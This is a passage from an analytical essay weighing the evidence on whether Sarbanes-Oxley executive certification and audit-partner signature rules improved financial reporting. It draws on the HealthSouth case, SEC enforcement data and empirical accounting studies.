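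The certificate doesn't contain the words "based on my knowledge" either, but prosecutors have to prove knowledge to get a conviction. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

It isn't obvious how anyone could knowingly certify a false report without doing so wilfully. According to Salky and Rosman (2004), in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*, the government's answer is that a wilful offender also knows that the law forbids the certification. They thought the courts would probably accept this. The distinction may not make much difference in practice, because few chief financial officers could plausibly claim they thought certifying invented sales was legal.

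Haste may partly explain why the two certificates differ. The ABA Committee on Federal Regulation of Securities (2003), a group of American securities lawyers, traced their history. The Senate's original bill used almost the same wording for both. Negotiators from the two houses then expanded the civil certificate into its six statements, apparently copying them from an earlier House bill, but didn't make matching changes to the criminal one. They left no report explaining why.

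Section 906 added less to the criminal law than its penalties suggest. Salky and Rosman point out that anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report could already get 10 years in prison. They add that an officer who knows a report is wrong can delay filing it until it is corrected. The company paid the fine for filing late, which was only $100 a day, although investors might react badly to the delay.

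### HealthSouth

HealthSouth ran a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. Prosecutors accused its executives of recording as much as $2.7 billion in fake revenue over six years, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to criminal charges: Aaron Beam, Michael Martin, William Owens, Weston Smith and Tadd McVay.

Smith was chief financial officer from August 2001 to August 2002. Speaking at the CU Denver Business School (2016), he said that at the height of the fraud the company made more than 126,000 false journal entries in one quarter. He stayed silent partly because he expected an investigation to ruin junior employees as well as executives.

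Around 14 August 2002, two weeks after the Act became law, Smith and others filed a false certificate for HealthSouth's second-quarter report. The Department of Justice said the report overstated the company's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion. The department believed the resulting criminal charge was the country's first for a false Sarbanes–Oxley certificate.

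Smith later told the Business Observer that the Act's certification requirement was "my wake up call". He said he quit two weeks before he was due to attest to the numbers but came under pressure to stay. In The Observer (2014), a student newspaper, he named the Act as one of his main reasons for leaving and refusing to continue the fraud.

These accounts suggest that Smith refused to sign, but *Former HealthSouth CFO Gets 27 Months* reports that he pleaded guilty to falsely certifying a financial report. The accounts would be consistent if he resigned at the start of August, gave in and signed, and then left the post before the next certificate was due. *CFO* also mentions speculation that he was worried about his wife, another finance executive at HealthSouth. He stayed at the company but moved to a job running inpatient services, away from the fraud.

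McVay replaced Smith as chief financial officer in late August, but the fraud continued. According to the later indictment of HealthSouth's founder, Richard Scrushy, the chief executive and chief financial officer at the time then certified a false report for the third quarter.

Prosecutors said Smith was the first person to report the fraud to the government. He and Owens pleaded guilty in March 2003. The SEC had been investigating HealthSouth since the previous autumn, so Smith may have been responding to the risk of discovery as well as to the new penalties. I think the certificate helped expose the fraud, but it can't have done so by making Smith check the accounts, because he already knew they were false.

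The judge sentenced Smith to 27 months in prison, the longest term in the scandal up to that point according to American Medical News' *Ex-HealthSouth CFO sentenced* (2005). He also had to forfeit $1.5 million. These penalties gave other reluctant signers little encouragement to come forward.

Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Prosecutors accused him of wilfully certifying the second-quarter report, causing others to certify the third-quarter one, and trying to get an amended version certified in March 2003. His lawyers argued that section 906 was too vague to be constitutional. The judge disagreed, but only one of the three certification charges remained when the jury began to deliberate.

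Prosecutors had testimony from all five finance chiefs and a conversation Owens had secretly taped. In it, Scrushy warned Owens that if he went public, "everyone goes down with you", but did not refer directly to fraud. The defence argued that Scrushy had relied on subordinates when signing the reports and knew of no wrongdoing. In 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

A lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* said that if the jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, a conviction for false certification would have followed naturally. The jurors had to work through 36 counts and a 37-page verdict form, so the acquittal is weak evidence about the certification charge in particular. But it does show the limits of a knowledge standard, because prosecutors still had to prove what Scrushy knew even though his signature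 proved that he had vouched for the report.

### Is a false certificate itself a violation?

The SEC enforces section 302 through civil cases, where it has less to prove than a criminal prosecutor. For years it was unclear whether a false certificate violated Rule 13a-14. The Ninth Circuit held that it does in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016), which settled the question for federal courts in the western states.

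The SEC sued Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a maker of water treatment units, alleging that they inflated the company's revenue by millions of dollars. The trial judge dismissed the certification claim, reasoning that the rule required officers to sign a certificate but didn't let the SEC sue them under it if the certificate was false.

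The appeals court reversed this decision. It held that the rule implicitly requires officers to be truthful, and that they need "a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". It wrote that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". The court did not decide whether Jensen or Tekulve had certified anything false. It sent the case back for a jury trial because the trial judge had cleared them of the other charges without a jury.

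The majority didn't specify what the SEC must prove about an officer's state of mind. The phrase "sufficient basis" sounds like a negligence standard, but the law firm Mintz (2016) reported that a concurring judge would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. Under that test, an officer who didn't bother to check would be much less likely to be held liable.

### How often the SEC enforces the rule

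*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) examines more than two decades of enforcement. It argues that section 302 covers negligent officers as well as dishonest ones, which would make violations fairly easy for the SEC to prove. Yet the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions under Rule 13a-14 against chief executives and chief financial officers from 2020 to 2024, or fewer than five a year. It filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year.

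According to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC has never brought a case against an officer solely for negligent certification, and apparently only one case rested solely on knowing misconduct. In almost all the others, the SEC added the certification claim to a larger fraud case. Most of the officers worked for small companies, and enforcement against officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was "nearly nonexistent".

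The SEC settles many certification claims based on negligence. But if an officer refuses to settle, Steinberg and Steinberg say, the SEC also brings a fraud claim in court. The certification claim is therefore useful mainly as a lesser charge in negotiations. Zito found a similar pattern in 2007, when the SEC seemed uninterested in false certificates unless there was also fraud or a serious accounting irregularity.

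These figures don't show how likely a false certificate is to lead to a sanction, because nobody knows how many certificates are false. If 4,000 companies each filed four reports a year, their officers would sign 160,000 section 302 certificates in five years. Two dozen cases would be a tiny share of those, but most of the reports may have been accurate. It matters more that the SEC doesn't bring cases for negligence alone. Certification should worry an officer who signs an unread report that somebody else has falsified, but the SEC has shown little interest in pursuing such officers.

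### Can a rarely used sanction still deter?

Officers respond to what they think could happen to them, and a 20-year maximum sentence may frighten them even if they have never heard of anyone serving it. Smith's experience supports this, because prosecutors had not yet charged anyone with false certification when he had his "wake up call" in August 2002. The companies that restated their results that summer also did so before the SEC had punished anyone under the new requirement.

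But both examples come from the first weeks of the new rules, when officers had no record of enforcement to judge by. An officer at a large company today can learn from a lawyer that the SEC rarely brings such cases. Smith also knew he was committing a crime, so his fear of prison is weak evidence of how an honest officer would decide whether to spend another evening on the accounts.

Shareholders can also sue. They usually need to show scienter, meaning that the officer intended to deceive or was severely reckless, and many have offered the certificate as evidence of it. Zito describes two federal appeals courts that rejected this argument in 2006 and 2007. One reasoned that if a certificate were enough, every accounting mistake would become evidence of fraud. It held that a certificate counts against an officer only if glaring irregularities or other "red flags" should have made the officer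 suspicious.

Private suits therefore give officers a reason to follow up on warnings, but little reason to look for problems. A certificate can still help shareholders who have other evidence. In a case against Lattice Semiconductor, a court let the claim proceed because the certificates and the other allegations together were strong enough.

Clawbacks come closer to strict liability. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay their bonuses and share-based pay for the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts. They must also hand over their profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The Ninth Circuit held in Jensen's case that section 304 applies even if the officers did nothing wrong themselves.

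This gives officers a financial reason to prevent misconduct by anyone in the company, whatever the officers have certified. But they can lose at most what they gained that year, and only the SEC can enforce the section. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2010) judged that the section had relatively little impact in its first eight years, partly because the SEC seldom pursued clawbacks except alongside other remedies.

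Cunningham (2025) told a U.S. House committee that officers' certifications should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate". This would be a large change, because the SEC would have to start bringing cases over careless certification alone.

The certification requirement was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR. The SEC's proposal on half-yearly reporting would make some officers certify less often but wouldn't remove the requirement.

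## Did CEO and CFO certification make financial reports more reliable?

American companies' accounts became more reliable after 2002 by some measures, at least for a few years. Nobody has shown that certification was the reason, because it was introduced alongside several other reforms. There is little evidence that officers found and reported weaknesses in their companies' controls before signing. Most of the research relies on indirect evidence from share prices and published accounts.

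### How investors reacted to the 2002 order

The SEC's June 2002 order was a useful natural experiment because it made officers swear to reports that investors had mostly already seen. If investors valued the oath, a company's shares should have risen when its officers signed. Researchers test this with abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the wider market doesn't explain. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is 1%.

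In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002) examined the 688 companies that had to respond by 14 August. They called certification a "non-event". Share prices didn't react significantly when officers certified, or when the deadline passed without certification from a few companies. Haslem told Yeager, in the university news story *FSU researcher*, that investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad. This is plausible, because more than 95% of the companies certified on time and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-known accounting trouble.

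Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, studied the same order and reached the opposite conclusion. Companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell their shares also narrowed. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that other traders know more than they do, so the narrowing suggests they were less worried about hidden bad news. The gains were larger at companies under investigation, clients of Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, and companies that were aggressive about when they recorded revenue, as one would expect if an oath helps most where investors have the most doubt.

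Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, found gains among 816 companies whose officers certified in exactly the form the SEC required. This result is hard to rely on because the paper reports an average standardised return of about 127. If certification had no effect, nearly all the standardised returns should fall between −3 and 3. The paper probably scaled them incorrectly.

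*Taking the Oath* (Griffin and Lont, 2003) compared the size of share price movements, in either direction, at 645 companies in the summer of 2002 with those at the same companies in the summers of 1995 to 2001. Prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order of 27 June, the passage of the Act through Congress on 25 July, and the SEC's proposal of 2 August to make all listed companies certify. They also moved more than usual around certificates filed on 14 August, mainly at companies that few analysts followed, but not around certificates filed on other days.

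Griffin and Lont argued that Bhattacharya and colleagues used methods likely to miss a reaction. For instance, the earlier study measured "normal" price movements over a period that included the days it was testing, which makes unusual movements on those days harder to see.

But large movements aren't a sign of confidence. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin wrote that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. The study's window for the June order also runs from the day before it to the day after, when investors were still absorbing the news about WorldCom. On 25 June, the company had disclosed a $3.8 billion misstatement, one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Subtracting the market's average movement doesn't remove the effect of investors wondering which other companies had done the same.

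### Why banks might be different

The most careful study with a positive result is *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003). Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 large banking groups covered by the SEC's order, all of which certified on time.

The first two banks certified on 31 July and had abnormal returns of more than 2%. Most of the others rose that day too, by 0.45% to 0.75% on average, before their own officers had signed. Hirtle attributes this to investors concluding from the first two certifications that the rest of the banks would probably certify too. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on the day it certified gives 0.85% to 1%.

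President Bush had signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the day before, so investors might have been responding to the Act instead. To test this, Hirtle looked at the next 25 largest banking groups, which fell below the order's $1.2 billion revenue threshold. The Act also covered them, but their shares showed no significant gain on 31 July or on the days when the larger banks certified. The smaller banks among the 40 did gain, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

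Banks may have benefited because outsiders find them hard to assess. A bank's main assets are loans, often to private businesses that publish no accounts. Its managers must estimate how many of these loans will go bad, and a slightly optimistic estimate can add a lot to profit. A bank can also swap safe securities for risky ones soon after publishing a report, leaving investors with outdated information.

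The pattern among the 40 banks partly supports this explanation. Banks gained more if they held more loans and securities for sale, or had lent more to businesses and commercial property developers. They also gained about 0.7 percentage points more for each step by which the two main credit rating agencies disagreed about them. However, banks whose profits analysts found harder to predict gained no more than the others. There was also good reason to expect a smaller effect at banks, since Federal Reserve examiners already reviewed their figures and spot-checked the underlying records.

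Hirtle also found that analysts' profit forecasts for the 40 banks moved closer together over the following year or so, compared with forecasts for the 25 smaller ones. A continuing duty to certify can't explain this difference, because the SEC extended certification to all listed companies at the end of August 2002, so officers at the smaller banks were signing too throughout the later period. The cause could have been the one-off oath about older reports, which might have improved the 40 banks' internal procedures, or something else that affected large banks.

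As with any market reaction, even a reliable gain of 1% would show that investors were reassured, not that officers had checked the accounts.

### Did companies manipulate their profits less?

The accounts themselves are a more direct measure of what certification was meant to improve. Researchers looking for manipulation often start with accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, since a company that delivers goods in December and gets paid in February records the profit in December. But accruals also depend on judgement and are easy to abuse. The regional manager's invented $10 million in sales would increase accruals by adding to profit without bringing in cash.

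Abnormal accruals are the part that a company's circumstances don't explain. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, calculated them by first predicting each company's normal accruals as a share of its assets:

normal accruals = [α + β × (ΔR − ΔC) + γ × P] / A

- A is the company's total assets at the start of the year.
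- ΔR is the growth in its revenue.
- ΔC is the growth in what its customers owe.
- P is the value of its property and equipment.
- α, β and γ come from fitting a similar equation to all companies in the same industry that year.

Suppose a company with $200 million in assets reports a profit of $20 million but takes in $8 million in cash. Its accruals are $12 million, or 6% of assets. If the formula predicts accruals of 2%, its abnormal accruals are 4% of assets, or $8 million.

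Large abnormal accruals don't prove that anyone manipulated the figures. Cohen and colleagues looked at 12 companies with very large ones and found that more than half had big write-offs or restructuring costs, while the rest had merged or were growing quickly. The measure is still informative, because all but one of the companies involved in the accounting scandals were among the most extreme 10% in 2000 and 2001.

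The study covered 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. Abnormal accruals grew steadily, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act, as lawmakers would have hoped. Most of the fall was in accruals that raised profit.

Over the same period, though, companies seem to have done more of what accountants call real earnings management, which means changing how they run the business to improve the reported profit. A company can cut research or advertising, or offer discounts in December to bring forward sales from January. It can also make more goods than it needs. If a factory costs $1 million a year to run and makes 100,000 units, each unit carries $10 of that cost. If it makes 200,000, each carries $5, so a company that sells 100,000 of them reports $500,000 more profit, because the other $500,000 of cost is recorded as part of the value of its unsold inventory.

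Cohen and colleagues found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, production costs rose above their expected level, while spending on things like research and advertising fell below it. In a survey the study cites, 80% of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target.

Certification does little to discourage companies from cutting spending to meet a forecast, because such cuts don't make the report false. A chief financial officer who cancels a research project for this reason can truthfully certify the resulting profit. If the Act did push companies from manipulating their accounts to making these cuts, their accounts became more accurate but some of their business decisions became worse.

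Later research has weakened both findings. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but had "mixed success" replicating the study. The trends depended on some choices of method, and the evidence that companies swapped one kind of manipulation for the other was weaker after the Act.

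*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* extended the data to 2018. After adjusting for other influences, it found that accrual manipulation fell at first but later returned to its earlier level, and that real earnings management fell instead of rising. Officers were still certifying every quarter in 2018, so if accrual manipulation did return to its old level, the signature alone wasn't enough to keep it down. The early improvement may have come from a fear after Enron that later faded, or officers may have taken the certificate less seriously once signing became routine.

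### Quarterly accounts and profit forecasts

Officers also have to certify quarterly reports, so quarterly figures provide a more specific test. After certification began, quarterly abnormal accruals shrank at companies that had previously managed their profits aggressively, but grew at companies that had done little of this. The decline at the aggressive companies looks like deterrence.

The pattern could also be regression to the mean. A company's abnormal accruals vary from year to year, partly by chance, so companies with unusually high figures in one period will tend to have lower ones in the next, and those with unusually low figures will tend to have higher ones. The two groups would then converge even if certification did nothing, which would explain why reporting seemed to get worse at the more careful companies. Researchers could test this by sorting companies the same way in an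 earlier period when no rules changed and checking whether the two groups still converged.

Researchers also look for manipulation by comparing reported profits with analysts' forecasts. Investors punish companies that miss a forecast even by a cent per share, so a company heading for 49 cents against a forecast of 50 has a strong reason to inflate its profit. Researchers therefore get suspicious when many companies exactly meet the forecast or barely beat it. Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that after certification began, companies became less likely to do this in the second, third and fourth quarters of the year. They became no less likely to do it in the first quarter, although officers certify that report too.

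Companies may also have become more cautious. Cohen and colleagues cite research by Lobo and Zhou, who found that companies reported their profits more conservatively after certification began. An officer who fears being sued for overstating profits has a reason to choose lower estimates. But a profit that is too low is also wrong, and an officer can lower an estimate without checking the accounts more carefully.

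### Weaknesses that officers did not report

The certificates also cover a company's controls, and officers can find a weak control by looking. For example, they might discover that one employee can both create a customer account and record sales to it. Section 404 of the Act requires management to report on controls each year, and the report must disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a serious error through.

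In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies whose controls were weak when they published accounts they later corrected. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had said their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The proportion that reported weaknesses fell over time.

Some officers probably hadn't looked hard enough, while others knew and kept quiet. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to report their weaknesses, which suggests incentives mattered. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to report them. Newcomers may notice more, and they can also blame problems on their predecessors.

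The 32.4% figure could make officers look worse than they are. If an officer finds a weak control and fixes it before it causes an error, the company has nothing to correct and never enters the sample. The study therefore misses many cases in which scrutiny worked.

Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses Provide Early Warning*, offer a better test of certification itself. They looked at 451 companies that received bad reports on their controls in the first year of section 404. Officers had certified these companies' reports under section 302 in the preceding quarters, but only 27% of the companies had warned investors about any of the weaknesses earlier that year. Investors in the other 330 or so first learned of them from the annual report.

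Belina (2018), in *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures*, notes that quarterly reports should give early warning of control weaknesses, but that auditors don't have to attest to the controls each quarter. At larger companies, an auditor must do so once a year. In most of these 451 cases, weaknesses became public only after someone independent had tested the controls, although officers had been certifying them for about two years.

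The earlier certificates may still have been true. A few weaknesses may have been new, and officers may have told the auditors and the audit committee about others, as the certificate requires, without telling investors. Companies that went on to sell shares were less likely to have given a warning, so some officers may have known about weaknesses they didn't disclose to investors. Warnings were more common at companies whose audit committees met more often.

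Officers also had a reason not to disclose weaknesses in their companies' financial controls. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses in their controls before the correction. The other 525 had not, though 314 of them acknowledged weaknesses afterwards.

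The companies that had given a warning were about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC, 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action, and 15% to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or chief financial officer within a year. The researchers suggest that a warning makes it difficult for managers to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

These comparisons accounted for the size and duration of the errors and for investors' reactions to the corrections, but the companies that gave warnings may still have had worse problems that the data didn't capture. Even so, officers who read these results would learn that finding and disclosing a weakness can be riskier than missing it. A knowledge standard creates the same perverse incentive, and here it affects the part of the certificate that lawmakers added to make ignorance harder to defend.

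### What executives do before they sign

Evidence about the officers' own behaviour is thin, and much of it dates from the first months. In July 2002, a lawyer told the legal publisher BNA (2002) that officers who hadn't scrutinised their accounts properly the first time might need a thorough re-examination of them before signing. On the day of the August deadline, Linda Griggs, a former SEC lawyer, said in PBS's *Vouching for Veracity* that companies had had time since June "to figure out how to get comfortable with signing". Some will have done this by rechecking the figures, and others by collecting assurances from subordinates.

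Accounting professionals interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy all agreed that certification would force top managers to get more involved in financial reporting. Auditors later reported that certification had improved the integrity of companies' accounts. Their opinion is some evidence, because they deal with chief financial officers all year, but they also have an interest in believing that the system they work in has improved.

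Engebretson and Meier (2011), in *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, surveyed several groups with a stake in financial reporting and found significant differences in how effective they thought certification was. Surveys like this record impressions rather than how long officers spend on a report or how many errors they catch.

### Separating certification from the rest of the Act

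Even if accounts did improve after 2002, certification may not have been the cause. Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, argues that the Act probably made it riskier to manipulate accruals because executives faced more legal liability, auditors were more independent, and the public knew more about aggressive accounting. Certification contributed only to the increase in legal liability. Cohen and colleagues say their analysis can't determine whether abnormal accruals fell because of the Act or because of bad publicity and the prosecution of executives.

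The timing of the reforms helps a little to separate the effect of certification from that of section 404. Officers began certifying reports in August 2002, but the first section 404 reports didn't appear until late 2004. Published section 404 reports therefore can't explain changes in 2003, although companies may already have been preparing for them. But 2003 also brought new rules for auditors and televised arrests of executives, so we can't tell how much of any change that year came from certification.

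The SEC's order created a comparison group for about two months, because smaller companies didn't have to swear to their reports. That is long enough to study share prices, as Hirtle did, but a company publishes at most one or two reports in that time, which is too few to show whether its reporting has improved.

Section 404 took effect at larger companies first, which allows a more useful comparison. According to the Journal of Accountancy, corrections to accounts fell by 14% in 2006 among companies that had implemented section 404, but rose by 40% among those that hadn't. Officers in both groups had been certifying reports since 2002, so certification alone did not stop corrections from rising at the smaller companies.

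The difference can't all be credited to section 404, because the two groups also differed in size, and small companies usually have fewer accountants. Companies that had reviewed their controls in 2004 and 2005 may also have found most of their old mistakes by then, while the others were still discovering theirs.

The effect of the whole Act is uncertain, and the effect of any one section is even harder to isolate. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of 120 papers, reported that well-informed people surveyed tended to think the Act had improved financial reporting. But the review also found it difficult to show that the Act had been beneficial overall, according to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014).

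Even a perfect comparison group wouldn't show whether certification makes officers check more. If abnormal accruals halved at companies that had to certify and stayed the same at identical companies that didn't, the chief financial officers might have begun comparing sales with cash receipts and catching other people's errors. Or they might have stopped inflating the figures themselves, which requires no checking. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to count the errors from lower down in the company, such as the regional manager's invented sales, that officers caught before they signed.

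## Does an auditor's personal signature improve the audit?

Rules requiring audit partners to be named give better evidence of a signature's effect than executive certification does, because they changed fewer things at once. An audit partner leads the team that examines a company's accounts. Audit firms already signed a report on every audit, and investors could already sue a firm whose report was wrong, so the new rules mainly made the partner's name public.

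Auditors also don't prepare the accounts, so they have to improve them by finding the company's errors and getting them corrected. A chief financial officer can make a report more accurate by no longer inflating the figures. If accounts improve after audit partners start signing, and nothing else has changed, the most likely reason is that the auditors checked more.

In the deterrence inequality, naming the audit partner publicly raises q, the chance that someone traces a missed error to the partner, and adds reputational damage to S. Colleagues already knew who led each audit, so q rises only because investors, other clients and rival firms can now find out too.

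### A signature in Britain, a form in America

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires the lead partner to sign the audit report "in his own name", according to a disciplinary document from the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator (FRC, *Amanda Nightingale Particulars of Fact and Acts of Misconduct*). The requirement took effect for financial years ending in or after April 2009. Signing exposes the partner to no additional civil liability (*Companies Act 2006, Section 504*). The reform therefore tests the effect of a public name and signature without any new threat of damages.

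The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, also began by considering a signature requirement. In 2009, it asked for comments on making partners sign, and suggested that "the act of signing itself" could make them feel more accountable, as the Sarbanes–Oxley certificates were supposed to do for executives. According to *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues, accounting firms objected that partners were already accountable, that signing would expose them to more lawsuits, and that readers would credit one person with the work of a team.

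The PCAOB consulted three more times and in December 2015 adopted Rule 3211, which covers audit reports issued from 31 January 2017. Partners still sign only the firm's name on the report. The firm names the partner on a separate form, Form AP, which is usually due within 35 days after the report first appears in an SEC filing. According to the PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants*, the names go into a searchable database, with an ID number that lets investors follow a partner from one audit to the next.

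The PCAOB chose to have partners named on Form AP rather than in the audit report mainly because of concerns about liability, as it explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). American law lets investors sue accountants who consent to being named in a company's offering documents as having certified its figures. A partner named in the audit report might fall under this law, but one named only on Form AP shouldn't.

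Someone at the firm must certify Form AP, stating that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. The certification covers the form, not the audit. Some commenters wanted firms to disclose the lead partner's share of the audit hours. That would have given researchers a direct measure of scrutiny, but the final form doesn't include this figure.

### The British results

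*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies hit an earnings threshold they had reason to aim for. Reported profits also became more informative to investors. Auditors issued qualified reports more often, in which they state that part of the accounts is wrong or that they couldn't check it. Audit fees rose.

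Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe. These comparisons generally suggested that audits had improved. In one, the signature requirement appeared to cut abnormal accruals by about 4% of a company's assets, a very large effect for a signature that added no civil liability.

The increase in qualified reports is the most direct evidence of scrutiny, because an auditor who qualifies a report has publicly objected to something in the accounts. But a nervous partner might also qualify a report unnecessarily. In a later theoretical model by Carcello and Santore, named partners gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is ideal. The higher fees are ambiguous too, since they could pay for extra checking or compensate partners for the risk to their reputations.

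Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, found that more analysts followed British companies after the signature requirement took effect, and that analysts' profit forecasts became more accurate and closer together. Liu compared these companies with ones in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had been signing for at least two years. Liu attributes only part of the improvement to better audits.

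### The American results

Li worked on both the British study and the American one, which began with a similar comparison of one year before the rule and one year after. The comparison covered between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Abnormal accruals fell, as did a score that estimates the risk of misstated accounts, and fees rose, but auditors also seemed to give more wrong opinions on companies' internal controls. Burke and two colleagues made the same kind of comparison, found lower abnormal accruals and higher fees, and concluded that the evidence supported the PCAOB's case for naming partners.

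Cunningham and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at companies affected by a rule with the change over the same period at similar, unaffected companies. If abnormal accruals fall by 3% of assets in the first group and 2% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule is the difference, a fall of 1% of assets. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

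They used three comparison groups:

- Large American companies that had already named their audit partner at a shareholders' meeting and kept a record of it on their websites.
- American companies whose auditors signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect.
- Companies listed in London, where partners had been signing since 2009.

Using the two American comparison groups, the team could not attribute a change in eight of its nine measures of audit quality to the rule. The exception was that companies became quicker to record bad news in their profits, relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% compared with the companies that had already named their partners, but not compared with either of the other groups. The British comparison, which covered fewer measures, showed no significant effect on quality.

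Each comparison group has weaknesses. Few people watch recordings of shareholders' meetings, so a partner named at one may still have felt more exposed when Form AP took effect. If so, the rule changed behaviour in the comparison group too, which would hide its effect. Partners who signed just before the deadline knew that their names would probably be public the following year. But the similar results are reassuring because the groups have different flaws.

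The study can't rule out a small benefit. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals runs from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%, which excludes a fall as large as the 4% in Britain. Abnormal accruals did fall at some riskier companies, such as those with weak controls, but other measures of quality didn't consistently improve there. The researchers ran dozens of these tests, so a few would have come out positive by chance.

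One year may also be too short, because the PCAOB expected the names to become more useful as partners built up track records. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) followed companies for up to three years after the rule. According to its abstract, audits generally improved, but in the body of the paper, the researchers couldn't reject the possibility of no effect once they used British companies as a comparison group.

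The same paper points out a problem with an earlier positive result in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao et al., 2019). The data came from 2013 to 2016, when naming the partner was voluntary, so companies with good audits may have been more willing to name theirs.

### Why Britain and America might differ

Signing a report may affect partners more than being named on a form that someone else fills in weeks later. This was the PCAOB's original theory, and investor groups complained that Form AP had weakened the effect. But the Netherlands also introduced a partner signature, and in 2014 Blay and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality there.

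Canada offers a better test because it introduced three ways of identifying the partner at different times and for different companies. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number on the report. Later, Form AP applied to Canadian companies also listed in the United States, and a third rule required audit reports to name the partner for those that weren't. This let Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) compare Canadian companies with each other in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*.

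The Canadian study used eight measures of audit quality in four tests, one for each format and one for the long-term effect of the permit number. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all of them positive, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. A name printed in a report isn't quite a signature, so the study doesn't settle whether signing matters, but its results give little reason to think that Form AP failed because of its format.

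American partners may also have had less room to improve. They already faced PCAOB inspections and fines, and the threat of class actions, which Cunningham and colleagues say Britain prohibited. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied a period when American partners' names were still secret. They found that when a company had to correct its accounts, its audit firm replaced the partner there and at other clients. Firms were evidently already holding partners to account, so publishing the names may have added little.

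This is plausible, but regulation was less strict in Canada than in the United States, so Canadian partners should have had more room to improve. Bédard and colleagues chose Canada partly for this reason and still found no widespread effect.

The financial crisis is a more convincing explanation. For British companies with a December year-end, the last accounts before the signature requirement covered 2008 and the first after it covered 2009. Many companies had big write-offs in 2008, which would have pushed up their abnormal accruals that year. Those accruals could then have fallen in 2009 even without the signature requirement. Bédard and colleagues also note that other parts of the Companies Act came into force around the same time.

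Foreign comparison groups remove the effect of the crisis only if it hit companies in each country equally. Cunningham and colleagues found that abnormal accruals at American and British companies had not moved in parallel even in the calmer years before Rule 3211, so they had to use a different version of the measure. If the trends differed in the mid-2010s, they could easily have differed in 2008.

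I think the crisis and the weak comparison groups probably explain much of the British result. Carcello and Li may still have found a real improvement, but nobody has found one as large in a country where researchers could compare similar domestic companies.

### How naming one partner could backfire

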